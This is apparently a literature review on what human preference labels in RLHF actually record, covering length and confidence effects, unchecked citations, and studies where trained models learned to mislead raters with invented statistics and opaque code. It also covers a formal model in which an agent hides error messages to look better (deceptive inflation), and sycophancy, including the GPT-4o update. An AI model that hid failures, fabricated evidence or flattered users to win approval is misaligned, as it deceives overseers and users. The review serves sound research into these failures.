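Confident wording made participants less likely to report a mistake, but it did not reliably increase their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system to make similar judgments. Participants rated both on seven-point scales. Average trust was 2.56 for hedged items and 2.70 for both neutral and confident ones, a difference well within chance, and agreement didn't vary reliably either. The planted errors had a much larger effect, with trust at 3.23 for sound reasoning and 2.22 for reasoning with an invented detail.

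These results may not carry over to preference labels. Each participant saw a single item rather than choosing between two responses, and moral scenarios leave more room for personal opinion than factual questions do. A developer who asks raters whether a response contains an error should expect confident wording to distort their answers. It is less certain that raters also prefer confident wording when the content really is the same, since the main evidence for that comes from the less controlled experiment.

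### Longer answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared the effects of length and correctness. They asked GPT-4 to write twelve answers to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, and edited by hand any that didn't follow instructions. Each answer was about 50 or 100 words long, and was either correct or contained one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The major errors were obvious. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

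Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 crowd workers with strong records on earlier tasks and made them wait 20 seconds before answering. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji summarised the votes as Elo ratings, a rescaled form of Bradley-Terry in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

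| Answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

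Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling a long answer with major errors lowered its rating by only 66. Based on their ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with 31% based on the experts' ratings. Even when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963), while the experts rated them 787 and 1040.

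The experts also preferred longer answers, but this result is less informative than the crowd workers' near-indifference to absurd errors. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since Wu and Aji note that level of detail was one of the judging criteria. The experiment also varied length and content together, so it can't isolate a preference for length itself. The expert ratings are imprecise too, because a given kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the 200 sampled comparisons.

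Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept the answer fixed while varying the explanation. A language model chose an answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, then explained it at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. In this part of the study, 179 participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct, mostly without the expertise to judge for themselves. They gave higher estimates after longer explanations, even though the answer was the same and so no more likely to be right. The longer explanations did contain different text, and participants may have taken their detail as evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people more likely to submit the model's answer as their own, whether it was right or wrong.

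### The same words, read and heard

Researchers can also keep every word of a response and change how raters receive it. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, converted 100 pairs of responses from PRISM to synthesised speech and randomly assigned raters to read or listen to them. Both groups received the responses one after the other and scored each on an unnumbered slider from 1 to 100. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. After an attention check in which one response was nonsense, 94 of the 106 recruits remained.

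Both groups gave longer responses higher scores, but the slope was about 40% steeper for readers (4.92) than for listeners (3.52). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length is harder for listeners to use as a shortcut because they can't skim a response or see its size at a glance.

They didn't manipulate length, so neither slope alone can show whether raters liked length itself or what longer responses contain. The difference between the slopes is more informative because both groups judged identical words. If raters valued longer responses only for their content, and valued it equally in both forms, the slopes would be the same. But raters may value the content less when they hear it. A long list that is easy to scan on a page is tedious to listen to, and listeners may have marked long responses down for taking more time. The smaller slope for audio therefore doesn't measure preference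 with the length bias removed. The statistical evidence is also weak (p = 0.045), and in follow-up tests the effect of length varied with the synthetic voice.

Whether raters read or heard the responses changed more than the effect of length. Based on average scores, readers and listeners preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each average comes from about nine raters and many pairs were close. Agreement was higher among pairs with a clear winner. In explaining their choices, readers used the words "detail" and "response" more often than listeners did, while listeners more often used "user" and "help".

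### How many pairs such an experiment needs

For formatting, *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a direct but very small test on people. Two raters each judged 30 pairs of responses, one in Markdown and one in prose, and chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five language models tested on the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, and *Judging the Judges* treats this gap as model bias. But even if all the raters' verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 69%, which is compatible with anything from a mild dislike of Markdown to a strong liking for it.

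How large should the test have been? Suppose raters truly choose the formatted response 60% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The required number of independent pairs, with one vote on each, is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

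The 1.96 is the number of standard errors required by a 5% test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of passing it. With only 60 independent pairs, the chance of detecting the same preference is about one in three. Smaller preferences need much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference from an even split. A true rate of 57% requires about 400 pairs, and a rate of 55% requires about 780.

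Extra votes on the same pair add less information than votes on new pairs, because raters who see the same two responses tend to react to the same peculiarities. If votes on a pair have a correlation of 0.3, five votes give about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The researchers would then need 86 pairs with five votes each, or 430 votes in total, to match 194 pairs with one vote each.

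## What do labels record when raters cannot check whether an answer is correct?

To judge whether an answer is correct, a rater has to compare it with something outside it, such as their own knowledge, a source, a calculation or a test. One search is enough to check which planet has the shortest day, but a rater may lack the training, documents or time to check a legal argument, a summary of a long report or a program of several hundred lines. They still have to choose a response, and the label doesn't record whether they checked it.

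A rater who can't check an answer can still judge how plausible it is from whether it is coherent, fits what they half remember, and comes with reasons and sources. Careless writers tend to make visible mistakes as well as hidden ones, so the answer with fewer visible mistakes may be right more often. But the label carries information about correctness only to the extent that plausibility and correctness are correlated, and training can break that correlation. If a policy learns to make all its answers look right, its wrong answers become as plausible as its right ones, and raters who judge the same way as before can no longer tell them apart.

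### Judging without knowledge or sources

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants were not experts, and for the trivia questions they were also told not to look anything up. The AUC, which here measures how well participants' estimates separated correct from incorrect answers, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", where 0.5 is pure guesswork. The statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two.

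The language models had better information about whether their answers were correct than their explanations conveyed. The probabilities they assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia questions. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A preference label from these people would mostly have recorded how convincing the explanation was.

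Participants' reliance on wording was sensible, but the wording of ordinary explanations carried little information about whether an answer was correct. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at judgments where the certainty expressed in the explanation happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

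Raters who can't check an answer may not notice how little they know. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims unaided or with retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. Unaided participants, who were mostly guessing, reported low confidence. Participants with help were confident when they were right, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were wrong. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.10). Discarding unsure or quick votes would therefore not reliably remove uninformed judgments.

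### Citations that nobody opens

Citations let raters check the evidence for an answer, but doing so can mean opening many pages. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on answers with citations through a public website, where visitors put questions to two anonymous language models with web search and could vote for the better response. In seven weeks it gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models. Responses to even simple factual questions had 5.7 citations on average, so a visitor would have had to open about eleven pages to check both.

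The researchers added features of the responses to a Bradley-Terry model, much as Movva and colleagues did. Responses with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209 on the log-odds scale. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers split the responses from about 800 conversations into individual claims and used a language model to classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

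A one-unit increase in the number of supporting citations, on the researchers' normalised scale, multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.34 (coefficient 0.29). The same increase in irrelevant citations multiplied the odds by about 1.31 (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest penalty.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Models that retrieved more web pages also cited more sources, and one model won an average of 63.9% of its comparisons with a larger search budget and 57.6% with a smaller one. Visitors may have been rewarding more thorough research, which also produced more irrelevant citations. The irrelevant category also includes inferences that went slightly beyond the source, a milder fault than citing a page on another subject. Still, if visitors had been opening the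 links, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. Their correlations with visitors' preferences were nearly equal, which suggests that most votes reflected the presence of citations and not their content.

Visitors' votes did vary with the type of source cited. Responses that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, and those that cited technical sites, blogs or social media won slightly more often. The researchers read rejected responses that cited Wikipedia and found that some used an encyclopedia article to answer a question about current events, when a news page would have been more up to date. A visitor can spot this mismatch from the site's name alone.

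### Does expertise help?

If raters judge by plausibility because they don't know the subject, experts should do it less. Wu and Aji's experiment supports this. Their experts rated short answers with major errors as far less accurate than correct ones, while their crowd workers rated the two almost equally. But most of those errors were absurd enough for an attentive layperson to notice, so the experts' greater care may explain the gap as much as their knowledge does.

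Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 samples from their website. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original visitor 68% of the time, compared with the 50% that random voting would give. Because this figure rests on at most 100 votes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%. A disagreement doesn't mean the visitor was wrong, because the visitor wrote the question and knew what they wanted from it, while the experts had to guess.

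Neither comparison can identify the tasks where expertise matters most. Wu and Aji used only general-knowledge questions, and Miroyan and colleagues report a single figure for all kinds of request. To rank tasks by the gap between experts and non-experts, researchers would need both groups to judge identical responses from several fields, with the same time and access to sources, and then check those judgments against verified answers. Time has to be equal because experts also judge by appearances when rushed.

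### What happens when training rewards plausibility

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited experienced people, gave them little time, and measured how their judgments changed after a policy had trained on a reward resembling human approval. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgments.

The first task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The language model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the question, the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which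 they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The 35 raters for the first task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The ten raters for the second were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, and during a training phase they dismissed people who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

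The policies were open models with seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained them against three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments.
- Also for QuALITY, a reward model that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison website.
- For APPS, a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

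The researchers chose the third rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule imitated raters well. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The verdicts were meant to record whether a program works, but they were closer to a record of whether it passes a couple of easy tests.

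Raters then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct. The researchers computed it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures are comparable.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
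|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, raters approved more of its outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. In the first row, raters were then wrong more than half the time. They worked at least as hard as before. They used their full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

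Raters' comments suggest how the outputs changed with training. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. Afterwards, the model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the real tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the real tests but failed the first test the rater wrote.

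As a control, the researchers trained the models on the true answers and all the real tests. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the imitation rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the training method was the same.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. In the QuALITY experiments, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an answer only for being convincing, not for being correct. The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer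 the question. The policy could therefore do little except guess and argue well. In the critics' rerun, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the second of the three experiments. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they didn't see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so that pattern seems to depend on the model or prompts.

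Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions this, and that a developer would consider such a setup a bug. Both arguments have some merit. A reward model that can't see the evidence is a fair, if extreme, stand-in for a rater who has no time to read it, but not for ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give the policy the information it needs to answer. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces this effect.

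The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the other QuALITY experiment. For the programming task, they made only a few small checks and found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings. They also suggest that a tight limit on output length might have encouraged dense programs. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They restored or removed the passage for the policy and the reward model together, so their results can't show which of the two needed it more.

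The figures from before reinforcement learning are the most useful for judging what labels record. Experienced, paid and attentive raters accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers about passages and 30% of the wrong programs, all from models that had not yet trained on the disputed rewards. The rewards still influenced the figures somewhat, because the figures cover only questions that the model also got wrong after training. That may be why the same starting model has two figures for QuALITY. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how well correctness labels match actual correctness when three or ten minutes isn't enough to check an answer.

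### A formal account: judging from part of the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the problem can arise even when a rater makes the best use of what they see, so more care would not always prevent it. The paper assumes a rater who observes only part of what a model did, forms a belief about the rest, and votes according to the value they expect.

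Let $s$ be everything that happened and $G(s)$ its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and assigns probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind it. The apparent value is the average over these possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

The rater's votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. With unlimited data, a standard reward model therefore learns the apparent value, up to a constant, and a policy trained on it maximises the average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true value, $J$. The rater can go wrong in two directions:

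$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

The first is overestimation and the second underestimation. Write $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
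- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. It gives the rater a fuller picture of its good work, but at a cost that makes the outcome worse.

Their example of the second is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

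An example based on theirs, with invented numbers, shows both failures. An AI agent has to install a program, and the rater sees only the log. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and skipping the job is worth 0. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user will discover it later.

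Suppose first that every success prints a message. A silent log then means the agent either skipped the job or hid a failure. A fairly trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, so a silent log has an apparent value of 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. If the agent hides errors, half its attempts end in a success worth 10 and half in a silent log, for an average apparent value of 4.4.

Suppose instead that failures always print an error, while a success prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long log. Reading that log wastes time, which lowers the value to the user by 2. A suspicious rater thinks an empty log has only a 10% chance of being a success, so its apparent value is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

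| Logging | What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success prints a message | Install, show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Success prints a message | Install, hide errors | 2 | 4.4 |
| Success prints a message | Skip | 0 | −1.2 |
| Success prints nothing | Install, short log | 3 | −1.5 |
| Success prints nothing | Install, long log | 2 | 2 |
| Success prints nothing | Skip | 0 | 1 |

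In the first situation, training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. Honesty looks better only if the rater believes that more than two thirds of silent logs hide a failure. In the second, training favours the long log, which is overjustification. The short log is truly the best choice, but no level of trust makes it look best. Once the rater gives a silent log more than a 20% chance of being a success, skipping the job looks best instead.

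Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training on apparent value leads away from the true optimum. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ is larger. It must therefore have a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$, which are the two failures.

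When the output is a written answer, raters may be unable to see whether its claims are true or how the model arrived at them. An invented statistic that a rater can't look up inflates the answer's apparent value, as a suppressed error message does. A dozen citations or a page of working that the user didn't need can resemble the long log, if the model adds them to reassure the rater and they make the answer worse for the user.

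The account assumes that the rater's beliefs don't keep up with changes in the policy. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would value it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. In the first situation above, such a rater would realise that there is now a failure behind every silent log and would value each one at −6. Real raters might grow suspicious too, but a reward model trained on their earlier votes would still score silent logs at −1.2.

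Lang and colleagues tested whether training improves when developers know exactly what raters believe and account for it. They used simulated raters in four cases where standard training had failed. Their method produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those results to luck. Even with this knowledge, developers can't use votes to distinguish between events that look identical to the rater. For example, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so developers can't tell whether the rater would mind the difference, even if they collect more votes on the same logs.

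## Do raters reward answers that agree with their own opinions?

Raters who can't check an answer may fall back on what they already believe. Suppose a user writes, "I think Mercury has the shortest day. Am I right?", and a rater prefers the response that says yes. The rater may favour any response that agrees with the user, or may also believe the answer is Mercury. We could test this by showing the rater the same question from a user who suggests Jupiter. A rater who favours agreement with the user would now choose the response that says Jupiter, while one who goes by their own belief would still choose Mercury.

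If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the model learns to suit its answer to whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. If they favour answers that match their own opinions instead, it learns to give those opinions to everyone. The two habits are certain to produce the same votes only in author-coupled labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because the user's opinion is then the rater's own.

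### Agreement with the user in Anthropic's early data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five chatbots of the time adapted their answers to users' beliefs. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

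They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 24 features, such as which response was more truthful, friendlier or better supported. Two of the features were which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and which agreed better with those the user had implied. Like Movva and colleagues after them, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the votes, but they included all the features at once, so each feature's effect holds the others constant. They combined the effects of the two agreement features because the regression couldn't reliably separate them.

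Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so a response that had more of the strongest feature and tied on all the others would be preferred about 56% of the time. When the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the features, matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Raters also preferred truthful responses more often, other things being equal.

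The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues' features were much less predictive on this dataset, perhaps because GPT-4 rated the regression's features using the whole conversation and not just the responses. But GPT-4 may also have rated whichever response it preferred as more relevant and informative, in which case those features would predict votes without explaining them.

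The result has two further limits. The agreement questions covered preferences as well as beliefs, so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as matching the user. And although Anthropic asked its crowd workers to choose as if they had written the requests, the regression didn't include the workers' own beliefs, so it can't separate agreement with the user from agreement with the rater.

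### Persuasive agreement with false beliefs

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each pair of responses, five crowd workers chose between one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why, without looking anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most plausible.

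The researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on the same comparison. It usually scored the correction higher too, but on the most plausible misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right", it scored agreement higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence that the model favors agreement, because the agreeing answer was a persuasive paragraph and the denial was a single sentence.

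To make the test hard, the researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The results therefore show how raters respond to polished falsehoods, not how often they would choose ordinary flattery.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the workers were not the users who held the misconceptions. A worker might have chosen the response that agreed with the user because they shared the misconception, found the argument persuasive, or liked that the response supported the user. To isolate the last reason, researchers would have to show the same two responses after a prompt that expressed the opposite belief, or no belief.

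### When agreement is appropriate

Later work confirms that preferred responses tend to be more agreeable, but gives less support to the idea that people generally reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where they didn't. A language model judged whether each claim in a user's message was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% and 93% of the time.

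The researchers applied this to three datasets and calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The table shows this difference in percentage points.

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
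| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures don't control for other features, so some agreeable responses may have won because they were longer or more polite.

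Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right for HH-RLHF, where the margin was much larger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, and for Community Alignment, where there was almost no margin. Chatbot Arena fits the conclusion less well. Its largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where flattery might do the most harm. But the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on so few could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

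When most of the user claims in a dataset are correct, raters may reward agreement because the user is right, but a model may still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Sycophancy has sources other than raters, so a sycophantic model does not prove that its raters rewarded agreement. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model judge, using rubrics that favoured values they expected to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, without further training.

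### Raters' own opinions as a predictor

There is much less evidence on whether raters reward answers that share their own opinions. Li and colleagues found that people favour responses supporting their own stance, but the finding comes from conversations between users and chatbots, where the user's opinion and the voter's are hard to separate. To separate them, researchers need to record what raters think and then have them judge answers to somebody else's question.

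In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their opinion on four of 20 divisive issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. For each issue, participants then read one AI response and said how much they approved of it. The researchers adapted the prompts from Reddit posts, so participants were judging answers to other people's questions. Some responses were a model's ordinary answers, while others argued for one side or gave each side a short paragraph.

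Raters' positions affected their approval. On average, the ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama received more approval from raters on the liberal side than from those on the conservative side. But approval of balanced responses was less than 10% lower than approval of responses that argued for the rater's own side. Every issue had at least one response that both sides approved of at high rates.

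That loss understates how much agreement matters, because a balanced response already contains half of what the participant believes. Comparing responses for and against the participant's side would measure the effect more directly. The experiment also asked participants to rate their approval of a single response, not to choose between two. Asking a more specific question might not remove the influence of opinion, since ratings of fairness and bias correlated strongly with approval. Stray and colleagues think all these questions captured the same ideologically motivated approval.

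Their data could also help separate the two effects, because the prompts range from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Researchers could check whether approval of a response that argues for the policy depends on the prompt's stance, the rater's stance, or both.

Raters can sometimes recognise a slant towards their own side. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared responses from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Democrats would not have noticed this lean if people simply treated their own opinions as neutral. But participants were judging slant, and a Democrat may notice a slant and still prefer the response.

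Other studies record raters' politics but not whether the responses agreed with their views. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), conservatives rated responses as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Politics did not significantly predict ratings of helpfulness or toxicity. Conservatives could have given higher sensitivity and emotional awareness ratings regardless of the views in the responses, so these differences don't show that raters reward agreement.

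*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) matches each participant's ratings to a detailed survey, but its design limits what it can show about whether raters reward agreement. Participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in their ratings may reflect differences in what they asked. Stray and colleagues add that PRISM doesn't record positions on particular issues, and that its participants didn't share prompts, so researchers can't compare how opposing groups rated the same response. No known analysis links PRISM participants' politics to their ratings.

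### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that separating raters from users would make models less sycophantic. Their theorems concern what happens when raters favour agreement with a user's false belief, and the conjecture concerns why raters might do so. Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, even if they don't share the belief, or because they do share it. In author-coupled labelling, the rater is the user, so the rater always shares the belief if the user was sincere. An independent rater may not share it, so independent labelling should weaken the second cause.

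A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much could change. Suppose a rater chooses the response that matches their own belief with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of raters hold the user's false belief. When one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the agreeing response wins with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$, the results are:

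| Who labels | Share holding the user's false belief | Votes for the agreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 100% | 70% |
| Independent raters, rare misconception | 10% | 34% |
| Independent raters, evenly divided | 50% | 50% |
| Independent raters, common misconception | 90% | 66% |

Independent raters help a great deal with rare misconceptions but hardly at all with common ones. They also change what the model learns from the remaining errors. Suppose some users favour a carbon tax and others oppose it. If users rate the answers to their own questions, both groups reward agreement with the user. If a panel that mostly favours the tax rates all the answers, it rewards support for the tax, whoever asked. The model then learns the panel's opinion, which may be undesirable but isn't sycophancy.

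Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, provide some indirect evidence for this distinction. They used survey answers to build preference pairs in which the chosen response argued for the option that a demographic group picked most often. The prompts raised a topic without stating the user's opinion, so the pairs rewarded the group's opinions but not agreement with the user. They trained four small models for each of 13 groups. Measures of sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the pattern varied by group, so training on a group's opinions didn't reliably produce a general habit of agreement. No raters judged these pairs, so the experiment can't show how real raters behave.

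Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, and no one else appears to have tested it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared datasets, but these differ in too many other ways for the results to confirm or rule out the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's users, who vote on answers to their own questions, strongly favoured agreement on invalid moral claims. Raters in Community Alignment also judged answers to questions they had asked, but they showed almost no preference for agreement.

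A proper test would have the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater state their beliefs, then judge the same responses. Miroyan and colleagues did part of this by comparing experts with visitors, but they did not report whether the visitors favoured answers that agreed with them.

### Users' feedback and the GPT-4o update

In a chatbot, the person who asked the question also rates the answer, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

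OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

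OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. The episode is consistent with the author-coupling conjecture, but it can't show that the same votes from independent raters would have done less damage.

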